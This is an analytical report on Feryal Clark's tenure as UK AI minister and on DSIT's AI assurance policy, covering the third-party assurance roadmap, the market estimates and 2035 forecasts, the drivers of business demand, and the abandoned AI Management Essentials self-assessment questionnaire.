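# Feryal Clark and the UK Government's AI Assurance Agenda

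## Feryal Clark's role and her argument for AI assurance

Feryal Clark is a British Labour politician who served as the UK's junior minister for artificial intelligence (AI) and digital government from July 2024 to September 2025. Her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promoted AI assurance because it expected assurance to make businesses more ready to use AI, and expected the firms that sell assurance to grow into a sizeable British industry. Clark signed the department's plan for that industry on 3 September 2025 and left the post within days.

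AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that looks for tumours in chest scans. Someone has to measure how often the tool misses a tumour and how often it raises a false alarm, then judge whether those rates are good enough for the clinic that would use it. The results also have to be explained to the people who sign the contract in a form they can act on.

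The company that developed the tool can do this work. It knows the model and the training data best, but it also wants to sell the tool. The hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), can run the tool on its own past scans, though it may have no staff who can examine how the system works. It can also use third-party assurance from an organisation that neither built nor uses the system. An outside firm has less of a stake in the result, but it can test only what the developer lets it see.

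These checks do not replace one another. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a buyer learns rather little from a result on one dataset without also knowing the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far it carries over to a new setting. The developer may report its error rate honestly, but that rate may still be wrong for a hospital with older scanners or sicker patients. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which Clark signed, nevertheless emphasises third-party assurers most. They can verify claims independently and serve firms with no expertise of their own, and DSIT says the public cares as much about who does the assuring as about how they do it.

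That raises the problem of who checks the assurer. In other industries this is the job of the quality infrastructure, the bodies that set standards, measure, certify and accredit. In the UK these are chiefly the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In the hospital's case, a BSI standard might set out how to test the tool for bias, and NPL might work out how to measure its error rate and the uncertainty around it. UKAS would accredit the firm testing the tool, which means confirming that the firm was competent to do so. Much of this was still being developed for AI when Clark's plan came out. UKAS, for example, was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify how organisations manage their AI.

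### Her post, and who did what

Clark joined DSIT on 9 July 2024 as a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks. According to the government's page on the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, she has a degree in bioinformatics, served as a Hackney councillor from 2006 and as the borough's deputy mayor, entered Parliament in 2019, and held opposition briefs in health and crime. Her listed duties included AI regulation, AI opportunities, AI transparency and ethics, cybersecurity, digital public services, digital identity, the Intellectual Property Office and the AI Safety Institute. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AI assurance is not listed by name. A later version of the page shows her as the only person to have held the title.

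Her superior was Peter Kyle, the secretary of state, who made several of the government's statements about assurance in this period. Kyle announced the department's assurance work on 6 November 2024, and techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the announcement. He also signed the foreword to that month's report on the assurance market, as the health technology outlet HTN noted in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology highlights growth opportunities, challenges, and priorities*. When he renamed the AI Safety Institute, he told Parliament that, through its work on assurance, his department was "making sure that we adopt this technology safely and responsibly", according to the 24 February record on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary business.

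Clark's own contribution came at the very end, on 3 September 2025, when she signed the foreword to the roadmap and announced it to the Commons in a written statement (UK Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the statement in the Lords that day and named her as its author, according to UK Parliament. In the reshuffle that followed, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle and Clark left her post, as Government Transformation's *DSIT overhauls ministerial team with new digital-focused appointments* reported. Clark had not carried out any of the plan by then, and Kanishka Narayan joined the department as the minister for AI on 7 September.

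### The argument in the foreword and the statement

Clark's reasoning is the same in both short texts. Businesses hold back from AI they do not trust, and independent checks give them that trust. Trust leads to adoption, which leads to economic growth. The checking is also an industry that can itself grow. Clark gave reasons for some of these steps and assumed others.

Clark's argument assumes that businesses hold back from adopting AI because they don't trust it. In the statement she called it critical that they have "the confidence to develop and deploy these technologies responsibly", and in the foreword she wrote that assurance lets firms invest with confidence. But she offered no evidence that a lack of trust is what stops them, rather than cost, a shortage of skills or having nothing useful to do with the product. Both texts mention "barriers" to adoption without listing them.

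Clark argued, up to a point, that independent checks supply trust. She wrote that assurance is a way of demonstrating that a system is trustworthy, and that outside firms can verify this independently and serve customers who lack the skills in house. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a hospital that cannot inspect a product has better reason to rely on a competent outside firm than on the seller. But the argument depends on the firm being competent, and DSIT says in the main text of the roadmap that the quality of what British assurers sell is "currently unclear". Most of the plan, including its proposal for a future profession of assurers, is meant to fix this.

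Clark did not address a further difficulty, which is that assurance can also lower confidence. A check is useful only if a product can fail it, and an honest audit of a poor tool should make the hospital less confident and stop the purchase. In both texts, assurance only raises confidence. The argument could be repaired by saying that assurance sorts good products from bad, so that buyers who would otherwise have stayed away start buying, and total adoption rises even though some sellers lose. That is plausible, but it differs from her claim because it depends on assurers publishing unfavourable findings about firms that may be their own customers.

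The claim that trust leads to adoption and growth is unsupported. According to the statement, an assurance market "will build confidence in and drive adoption of AI", but there is no estimate of how much adoption a given amount of assurance would bring. A firm may trust a tool but have no use for it, or may buy one it does not trust because its competitors already have.

Clark's description of assurance as an industry was better supported, because she had figures. The foreword puts the UK market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what a sector produces, less the goods and services used up in producing it), and it cites British strengths in professional services and technology. The forecast for 2035 is "over" £18.8 billion in the foreword and "as much as" £18.8 billion in the statement, in both cases only if the barriers to AI adoption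 come down. Clark argues that assurance will increase adoption, which will in turn expand the assurance market. Such feedback does occur in real economies, but a forecast that assumes high adoption cannot also be evidence that assurance will cause it.

### What else she said about assurance

Clark said little about AI assurance, and her clearest remark is a written answer of 23 June 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An MP had asked whether DSIT had assessed what happens to operational trust when an AI model gives different outputs for identical inputs. The question matters for assurance because a system that passes a test once may answer differently the next time. Clark replied that the department was supporting a "growing, competitive, and dynamic AI assurance ecosystem", that assurance can raise confidence, adoption and growth, and that the government was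 also training workers in AI skills. She did not say whether anyone had made the assessment, or how one would assure such a model.

The introduction to the roadmap, published ten weeks later, repeats the central sentence of that answer almost word for word. The sentence was the department's standard line, so it is little evidence of what Clark herself thought.

Clark gave the morning keynote at techUK's digital ethics conference on 4 December 2024. According to the summary in techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2024), which is not a transcript, she presented AI Management Essentials, DSIT's draft self-assessment questionnaire, as one of the tools that would build trust by helping small firms use AI ethically. In a March 2025 interview, published as UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), she complained that the previous Conservative government had "spent far too much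 time talking about doomsday scenarios" and too little on practical uses, though she credited it with founding the AI Safety Institute. She showed the same concern with public confidence there, but did not connect it with assurance in the portion that is free to read.

In a letter written a week before the roadmap, Clark (2025) replied to campaigners who wanted better public education about AI. She agreed that public trust "depends on sustained engagement and understanding" but did not mention assurance. Her reply is compatible with the roadmap's case for assurance, since a hospital's purchasing team and its patients may need different things before they trust a scanning tool. However, the roadmap conflates these two kinds of trust when it cites public opinion to support a service that businesses buy from other businesses.

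Clark also did not mention assurance when asked in July 2025 how the government was raising awareness of AI's risks. She said that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks" and pointed to the National Security Strategy, a government analysis of long-term risks and the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2025). These are only a handful of answers, but in them she associates assurance with adoption and growth, and the Institute with security.

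### Her view of regulation

Clark never proposed making AI assurance a legal requirement, though that would make it matter more and sell better. In Cullen (2025), *There is a Real Opportunity Now*, an interview for Entrepreneur UK published on 5 August, she said the government was working on a law to prepare the country for "AI security risks", and that she was keen for it to drive innovation and investment too. She praised the existing sector-specific regulators and said the country was "in a good place when it comes to regulation".

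According to techUK's summary of her keynote, the legislation Clark had in mind covered only the most powerful AI models. A minister in the Lords said in June 2025 that the government hoped to open a public consultation on its proposals before the end of the year (Westminster Brief, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*). For all other AI systems, Clark kept to existing policy. Asked in July whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, she did not say yes or no, but replied that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by expert regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under this approach, the bodies that already oversee medicine and patient data would regulate the scanning tool under existing laws.

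Narayan has kept to this approach. In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulation was "primarily sector-led", and that in most areas regulators judge compliance after a product is on the market. When pressed on whether anything must happen before an AI system goes into use, such as an impact assessment or a declaration of compliance, he gave no single answer. The exchange is in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript that neither the members nor the minister had yet had the chance to correct. Because there is no general requirement of this kind, UK firms mostly buy assurance because they want to or because a customer insists. Clark's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that businesses want trust enough to pay for it.

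### Where the work sits in government

The assurance work began in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside DSIT. In January 2025 the department announced that it was splitting up the unit. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, later described the split in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025). Work on responsible AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, and the team that studies public attitudes went to Digital Inclusion. AI assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, together with the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects. The move suits Clark's argument that assurance is a means to adoption and growth. It also separated the people who promote assurance as a source of trust from those who measure public trust.

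Assurance remained part of government policy after the change of minister. On 20 May 2026, Narayan named a wider assurance sector as one of three parts of the government's effort to ensure that AI develops responsibly, along with the AI Security Institute and regulation at the point of use (quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

It has also outlasted DSIT, which Andy Burnham abolished after becoming prime minister in July 2026. Kyle, who had moved to the business department the previous September, left the government. Narayan rose a rank, and the official *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he is the first AI minister to attend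 cabinet. He still held the post on 2 December, when he announced contracts for two British AI companies in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

Narayan is therefore the responsible minister, but it is less clear which of his two departments handles AI assurance. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moves AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and makes the business department responsible for supporting new and emerging sectors. It has no entry for AI assurance. The Cabinet Office is more likely, because Narayan works from there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. But assurance could just as easily belong to the business department if the government sees it mainly as a young industry that needs help. Clark's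 argument for assurance would support either choice.

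## How large the UK market is and what would make it grow

Most of the market figures Clark used came from research Labour had inherited. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published on 6 November 2024 with a foreword by Peter Kyle, combined several commissioned studies. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the assurance market and how fast it might grow. DG Cities, a research company, surveyed 1,347 business leaders online and interviewed 30 senior ones, and Thinks Strategy and Consulting ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

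Frontier's contract was worth £159,725 and ran from late November 2023 to 22 March 2024, according to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website. Labour took office that July. Clark's foreword gives the market's value as a 2024 figure, but Frontier probably used data from 2023 or earlier.

### Who the 524 firms are

Frontier estimated that 524 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA) and employing 12,572 people. Only 84 of them specialise in it. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are "in-house adopters", presumably companies that check the AI they use themselves.

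Without the developers, the total falls sharply to 299. There is a case for including them, since a developer that sells testing tools to other companies is a real supplier and can act as a third party for others' systems. But the published total does not separate these developers from those that check their own products, which is the kind of assurance Clark's plan was meant to supplement.

The diversified firms and in-house adopters make up a large share of the firms in the market but employ very few of its workers. DSIT reports that specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 workers for the other 215 firms, or just over two each on average.

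Specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, or about £4.3 million per firm. That average is high for a group of mostly very small companies, so a few larger ones probably account for much of the £0.36 billion. A hospital that wants an outside firm to test a scanning tool is therefore choosing from a market closer to £360 million than £1 billion, plus any diversified firms that do such work.

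DSIT also inferred rapid growth from the number of specialist firms, which was about five times the 17 found by a 2023 government study of the whole AI sector. Some of that rise may be real, but a search designed to find assurance firms will find more of them than a general survey of AI companies.

In the introduction to the 2025 roadmap, DSIT says its 2024 analysis identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms, not 524. It does not explain the difference. The main text of the 2024 report does not include the lower figure, and no combination of its four categories adds up to 161. The most likely explanation is that 524 covers all firms selling assurance in the UK, while 161 covers only those based there. If so, more than two-thirds of the suppliers are foreign, though their British offices still provide jobs and output.

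### The two forecasts for 2035

Frontier Economics projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035 if it kept growing at about the pace of the previous five years. In its summary of the study, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, it said this could happen "even if many of the current market barriers persist".

Kyle wrote in his foreword that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". Most readers would take this to mean that reaching £6.53 billion depends on government action, but Frontier projected that the market could reach that size without new policy. The two statements are compatible if "beyond" is read strictly, so that action would bring growth above £6.53 billion. DSIT did not estimate how much its own measures would add.

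DSIT gave no source or calculation in the roadmap for its higher forecast of £18.8 billion, and Frontier's summary includes only the lower forecast. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) cites Frontier for the market's current size but the roadmap for the £18.8 billion. Both forecasts are in GVA, but it is unclear whether they count the same activities.

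The two forecasts refer to different barriers. Frontier meant problems within the assurance market, such as buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. The £18.8 billion forecast depends on removing whatever stops businesses from using AI, which might be cost or old computer systems. Most of the roadmap deals with problems within the assurance market. Even if DSIT carried out the whole plan, the market could fall short of the higher forecast if AI adoption stalled for other reasons.

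The growth that each forecast implies is easy to work out. From 2024 to 2035 is eleven years, so the annual rate is the final value divided by the starting value, raised to the power of 1/11, minus one:

- (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5% a year
- (18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30.4% a year

At the lower rate the market doubles about every four years, and at the higher rate about every two years and seven months. If the £1.01 billion is actually a figure for 2023, the rates fall to 16.8% and 27.6%. Young industries grow this fast, but few sustain that pace for eleven years. The lower forecast only extends five years of growth that started from a very small base.

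The higher forecast looks large beside the AI industry itself. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the revenue of the entire British AI sector at about £23.9 billion in 2024. Assurance at £18.8 billion would be nearly four-fifths of that, and the share would be even higher if both were measured in GVA, which is normally smaller than revenue. But the sector's revenue had risen by about 68% in a year, and if it keeps growing at even a fraction of that rate, £18.8 billion will be a much smaller share by 2035.

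Kyle offered cybersecurity as a precedent, writing that Britain's cybersecurity assurance ecosystem was worth nearly £4 billion. That seems to be a mistake, because an earlier independent report on the UK government's website gives the same figure for the whole cybersecurity industry's contribution in 2019. If assurance was only part of that industry, the precedent is much weaker than Kyle suggested, and even the lower forecast would make AI assurance bigger than all of British cybersecurity was in 2019.

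Global forecasts are also uncertain. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why AI auditing is concentrated in rich countries, cites a projection that the world market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would mean more than doubling every year. The 2023 figure is also hard to reconcile with Frontier's UK estimate of £1.01 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion, which would be about four-fifths of the world market. The two figures must cover different things, and the paper notes that projections vary widely with definitions.

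Frontier also estimated unmet demand, the gap between the market's current turnover and what buyers might spend, at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. Even the bottom of the range would be a substantial opportunity, but the top is almost five times as high, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much more British firms would buy.

### What businesses know about assurance

The survey reported in *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) offers more direct evidence on why demand is low. It found that 86% of leaders whose organisations already used AI expected to keep using it, but only 44% were comfortable showing that their systems complied with UK regulations. Of those who were not, 52% blamed poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach, 50% limited understanding of assurance techniques, and 48% limited understanding of assurance in general.

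Familiarity with the techniques varied enormously:

| Technique | Respondents familiar with it |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard or legal requirement) | 61% |
| Model card (a short document on a model's uses, performance and limits) | 37% |
| Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave) | 35% |

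Companies used the techniques at the top long before AI. A manager may know about risk assessment from fire safety but have no idea how to assess a scanning tool that works less well on one group of patients. So the 98% figure doesn't show that nearly every firm can assess the risks of AI. The lower figures are more informative, because red teaming and model cards are closer to what a specialist assurer would sell.

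Only 10% of respondents preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", while 30% preferred "AI governance". One interviewee in finance called "AI assurance" "too woolly". The choice of term matters because a bank could be buying a lot of assurance as "risk management" without ever looking for an assurance firm.

Houghton and King measured what leaders knew and how confident they felt, but not what they would pay for. A firm that is unsure of the rules may hire an assurer, but it may also delay the AI project, or continue in the hope that it won't be questioned.

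### The platform and the terminology tool

To address this lack of understanding, DSIT planned an AI Assurance Platform, a website that would bring together guidance, tools, services and standards for firms that could not tell which of them applied. The site would host DSIT's existing introduction to assurance, a collection of example techniques and a new "AI Essentials" toolkit modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government's basic cybersecurity scheme. The first part of the toolkit would be AI Management Essentials, the self-assessment questionnaire.

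The second project was a terminology tool that would define the main terms in British and foreign frameworks and show how they relate. A British assurer could then explain its work to an American customer whose government uses the term "AI risk management". DSIT had begun work on it with the National Physical Laboratory and the US standards agency, NIST. The business leaders in DG Cities' study broadly supported the idea but disagreed about the format, and some worried that firms would mistake a list of techniques for a list of legal requirements.

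On 6 November 2024, DSIT wrote only that it was "seeking to develop" the AI assurance platform, but Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI assurance platform for enterprises* (2024) gave that day as the launch date.

Neither project is among the actions in DSIT's roadmap, published ten months later. Both are also missing from *One year on*, a notice from the trade association techUK for a September 2026 meeting to review the roadmap. The notice lists the roadmap's four strands of work and a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory. DSIT may have finished part of either project without publicity, but by 2025 its published plans had moved from informing buyers to improving the supply of assurers.

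### Does demand need legal duties?

In 2024 DSIT argued that demand was low mainly because firms understood too little about the risks of AI, the rules that apply to it and the use of assurance. It expected them to buy assurance once they understood these things. It said firms would need assurance to demonstrate trustworthiness and compliance "regardless of the regulatory framework around them". Frontier found that most current buyers want to protect their reputations, which gives this argument some support because that motive does not depend on new law.

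However, concern for reputation only pushes businesses to reduce risks if customers notice those risks. Participants in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark, and they worried about a fairly narrow range of harms. DSIT concluded that consumers' choices do not give businesses a clear signal about which risks to reduce. The signal is even weaker in the hospital's case, because patients do not choose the scanning tool and may never learn that it missed something.

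Frontier Economics identified four market barriers: information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market, failures of coordination, and positive externalities, which are benefits that go to people other than the buyer. Better information would not remove the last one. Suppose one hospital pays for a thorough test of an AI tool and the seller then fixes a fault that the test found. Every other hospital that uses the tool gains without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Even a perfectly informed hospital would buy less testing than the health service as a whole needs. The usual remedies are to subsidise testing or to require it.

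Frontier's five areas for policy were awareness, accreditation, research funding, consortiums and incentives for the uptake of assurance. DSIT took up the first four in some form in 2024 or 2025. The closest it came to an incentive was the idea of building its self-assessment tool into public procurement.

Firms also have some reason to pay for assurance voluntarily. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) argues that good risk management saves them money on damage, disruption, insurance and lawsuits. Where it does, they should not need to be forced to buy assurance. The case for requiring it is stronger where the losses fall on someone else, such as a patient or a rejected job applicant.

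Law already appears to create demand for AI assurance. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the main customers of specialist assurers. All are heavily regulated, but mistakes in these industries are also expensive, so regulation may not be the only reason they buy assurance. DSIT also cites a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators work together, suggesting that more UK buyers were looking to foreign legislation such as the EU AI Act and New York City's bias-audit law. When a British firm buys an audit because of such laws, regulation rather than trust prompts the purchase.

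A duty to assure does not necessarily create work for independent assurers, though. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems but lets many developers do it themselves. New York City's law is more favourable to outside firms because it requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. But it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and in practice employers are the first to judge whether theirs do. An employer that decides the law does not apply will not buy an audit unless the city checks, so demand for audits depends on how well the city enforces the law.

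British defence and security bodies show the same difficulty. Karner and colleagues conducted 15 interviews with government representatives and assurance providers in the sector. They found that demand for assurance came partly from policy requirements, and also from the danger of serious errors, the wish for an operational advantage and the need to check suppliers' claims. Yet national security organisations with skilled staff did most of their assurance in house. Organisations went to outside firms when they lacked skills or resources, wanted independent testing or thought it might be cheaper. If a policy requires assurance but does not specify that it must be independent, organisations may therefore do much of it themselves, leaving the market fairly small.

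Another objection to British rules is that the country is too small to impose them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on UK regulation, warns that companies might leave the British market rather than meet requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. The paper discusses rules for developers of the most advanced models, and for those rules the worry is serious. The objection is much weaker against a duty on organisations that use AI. A hospital cannot leave the country to avoid an audit, although its supplier might refuse to cooperate with one.

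The legislation that Labour promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 would have done little for most assurance firms, because it was aimed only at the developers of the most powerful models. In March 2025 an expert quoted in *Where are we now with AI assurance*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, thought a law with the same narrow focus might emerge towards the end of the year. In 2026 ministers were still relying on the existing sector regulators. DSIT's own research suggests that this delay weakens demand, because firms unsure of future rules have a reason to put off paying for assurance that might turn out to be the wrong kind.

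Insurers could create demand for assurance without legislation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, points out that an assurer that approves a bad system risks its reputation but does not bear losses in proportion to the harm. An insurer has to pay claims, so it has reason to find out which checks work and to turn away clients that skip them. This would also deal with part of the externality, since the insurer applies what it learns from one client to the rest. However, it depends on firms wanting the insurance and on insurers having enough claims to learn from.

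techUK described this as already happening in September 2026, with investors asking for assurance evidence, insurers taking it into account and procurement teams writing AI governance into contracts. It gave no figures, and as the leader of the industry's advisory group on the new profession it has an interest in a growing market. But it is notable that even the trade association put the demand down to people who can withhold money or cover, and not to better-informed buyers. The government is in that position itself whenever it buys AI, and could ask its suppliers for evidence of assurance without passing a law.

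## The AI Management Essentials tool and why it was dropped

DSIT had considered asking government suppliers to provide evidence of this kind by completing its AI Management Essentials (AIME) questionnaire, which was to be free, and voluntary for everyone else. Kyle announced the consultation on the draft at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *DSIT launches ‘Assuring the Future of AI’ report and public consultation on*. DSIT took comments for twelve weeks, spent a year on its response and then decided not to publish the tool.

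### What the questionnaire covered

According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), AIME assessed an organisation's processes for developing and using AI rather than the AI products themselves. A company with a written policy, a full inventory and regular reviews could therefore do well on it while using an inaccurate product. DSIT meant the tool mainly for SMEs and start-ups, though any organisation could fill it in, and completing it did not lead to a certificate.

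DSIT drew the questions from three frameworks:

- ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a firm can get a certificate for meeting it.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing risks.
- The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants.

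DSIT identified themes that the frameworks shared and turned them into questions. It did not say which framework each question came from, but some resemblances are clear. ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on policies, records and periodic reviews, and NIST's framework emphasises risk thresholds and monitoring. The EU AI Act regulates training data and technical documentation, which also have their own questions in AIME. Completing the questionnaire did not make an organisation compliant with any of the three.

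The draft, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), has ten sections in three groups. The internal processes group covers the organisation's record of its AI systems, its AI policy and fairness. The risk management group covers impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation and data protection. The communication group covers how people can report problems and what the organisation tells others about its systems.

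Most of the questions are short, such as "Do you have an AI policy for your organisation?" The choices are usually yes or no, or all, some or none of the organisation's systems. For "Do you respond to concerns in a timely manner?", DSIT suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb.

DSIT intended the final tool to give a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but left both out of the consultation draft. That made the draft hard to judge, because a firm that answers "no" needs to know what to do next. Responsible AI UK (2025), a publicly funded network of researchers, pointed out that it could not review the scoring or the advice.

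### A worked example

A hypothetical firm of 30 people has bought a tool that screens CVs and ranks the applicants. The office manager interviews those at the top. She starts to complete AIME.

She begins with the record of AI systems. She lists the CV tool in a spreadsheet and ticks "yes". The next question is whether the firm requests and receives documentation from outside providers. The vendor has sent a user guide, so she ticks "Yes, always". She may have asked for the wrong documents, but the draft doesn't advise which ones to request, a gap ICAEW complained about in *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025).

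Because the tool helps to make decisions about people, she also has to complete the section on fairness. One question is whether the firm has a clear definition of fairness for this system. It has none, so she answers "Not for any", which takes her to the next section and skips the questions about detecting and monitoring unfair outcomes.

She and the owner have discussed what could go wrong, so she says that they do risk assessments. She is less sure whether they check that the tool performs as expected. They see how well the people they hire do the job, but they never find out whether the rejected applicants would have been better.

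The firm does not train its own AI, so in the data management section she skips to a single question about contracts with companies that process personal data on its behalf. The firm has a contract with the vendor.

She gets stuck on the questions about bias. DSIT asked whether the firm had records of "the full extent of the data" used to train a bought-in system. Only the vendor knows what data it used, so she has to answer "Not for any". She then skips the next question, on whether the firm does due diligence on the data. Yet according to DSIT's own note, due diligence can include asking the developer for the results of a bias audit. The firm could do that without seeing any training data, and it is probably the most useful step she could take, but her earlier answer means the questionnaire leaves it out.

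She finishes with a fairly respectable set of answers and still does not know whether the tool marks down women or older applicants.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, thought that few organisations could say yes to the question about training data, because many AI providers do not document their data fully. It suggested asking instead whether the organisation had reviewed whatever documentation was available. It made a partial exception for the developers of large language models, which it said generally publish such documents. Responsible AI UK was more worried about these models, and said the lack of transparency about their training data was becoming a significant problem. Both can be right, since a developer can publish a long document that says little about the data.

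ICAEW suggested that suppliers could share their own AIME answers or an independent report with customers. In the example, the vendor could answer the questions on training data that the office manager had to skip. The form might therefore have been more useful to small buyers if the vendor had filled it in, though it would still have described the vendor's processes rather than the tool's accuracy.

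### The case for AIME

The consultation closed on 29 January 2025. It had 16 questions, 11 of them about the tool. DSIT analysed 65 responses from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services. It reported that the "vast majority" thought AIME was valuable, but gave no counts and did not say how many respondents were small firms.

The best argument for AIME was that it gave beginners somewhere to start. *BCS’ Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six members of BCS, the professional body for IT. One of them, the security consultant Steve Sands, thought that the draft covered the essentials and that forcing firms to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 would be much more onerous. CIPL liked the plain language, and CIPD, the professional body for human resources, also called the tool clear and easy to understand in *Our response to the consultation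 on AI Management Essentials tool*. Responsible AI UK did not think it too burdensome, because many of the questions resembled the data protection assessments that firms already do.

There is also a little evidence that the tool could change what firms do. ICAEW had some SMEs try the draft, and a couple realised they had never thought of having an AI policy and would now consider one. Another BCS member, the digital economy professor Alan Brown, said the value lay in the thinking people do before they tick a box. If so, even a crude questionnaire can help if the people filling it in want to learn.

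Many firms would not complete AIME without a reason to, so DSIT proposed that organisations selling AI to the government might have to complete it and show that they met a baseline. An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would be a strong incentive.

### The case against it

The draft was too technical for many of the firms meant to use it. ICAEW argued that most SMEs use AI rather than build it, and that many would struggle with the questions even with the explanations provided. Some would not know which of their products contained AI. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology officer, an AI ethics officer or a human resources manager might help complete the form, but a firm of 30 people is unlikely to have all of these. Gill Ringland of BCS noted that in many small companies the chief executive does these jobs, and thought they would give the form low priority.

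This may be partly because of how DSIT tested AIME. Before the consultation, DSIT ran three pilots with industry and three workshops, and it reached SMEs through techUK, whose members are technology companies. ICAEW suspected that this engagement was why the tool seemed to suit technology firms best.

Filling in the form was only part of the burden. A small firm would probably score badly and get a long list of improvements it could not afford. Some of the SMEs in ICAEW's trial said that businesses might find the tool daunting and decide not to use AI. That is a problem for Clark's argument that assurance makes firms more willing to adopt AI. A firm that cannot manage a CV-screening tool may be better off without one, but questions designed for riskier systems could also put off a firm that only wants to extract figures from invoices.

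Using one form for everyone made these problems worse. A company that trains models, a company that buys a CV tool and a shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails have different risks and know different things. CIPL, however, thought AIME was not comprehensive enough for large organisations and had too few questions on matters such as human oversight.

Nobody would have checked businesses' answers. ICAEW observed that the form required no evidence, so businesses could answer "yes" to every question whether or not they had the processes. Even honest answers might have been uninformative. Responsible AI UK noted that fairness has so many meanings that it is easy to tick the box, and ICAEW warned that a firm could get a false sense of assurance from having a poor process.

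This weakness matters more in procurement. A firm that uses AIME privately has no reason to lie. Once a contract depends on the answers, admitting a gap can cost the firm money, so the questionnaire becomes less useful for finding gaps. Brown expected vendors to give superficial answers unless the officials reading them had the expertise to probe further. Other respondents told DSIT that it would need a way to audit the answers. Auditing would have made AIME more credible but also more expensive, and would have moved it from self-assessment towards the third-party checks that DSIT was promoting separately.

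Most respondents thought the requirement could hurt small suppliers, because large companies have staff to deal with such forms. Responsible AI UK disagreed, and Brown said that vendors ought to be able to provide this information anyway. Brown has a point where the system is risky, since a supplier's small size is a poor reason to ask fewer questions about a tool that affects people's benefits.

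### The decision not to publish

DSIT announced its decision on 6 February 2026, five months after Clark had left. It said in its official response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), that it "will not be publishing AIME" and therefore would not require it in procurement. It planned future guidance for SMEs that deploy AI, covering only the basic governance they need.

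DSIT had probably started to move away from AIME while Clark was still the minister. On 19 August 2025 it gave the National Physical Laboratory a contract worth about £67,000 to help develop new guidance. In the contract notice, DSIT (2025) said it was responding to the consultation with two publications, both due that September. One of them, "AI Govern", would help organisations that deploy AI to manage it and assure their systems. Clark's view of the change is unknown. The PDF of the eventual response, DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025), is dated December 2025 on its cover, so it seems to have been ready about two months before DSIT published it.

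DSIT dropped AIME mainly because it judged the tool too broad to suit organisations of different sizes and roles. It also pointed to existing support, such as the government-funded BridgeAI programme, which helps businesses adopt AI.

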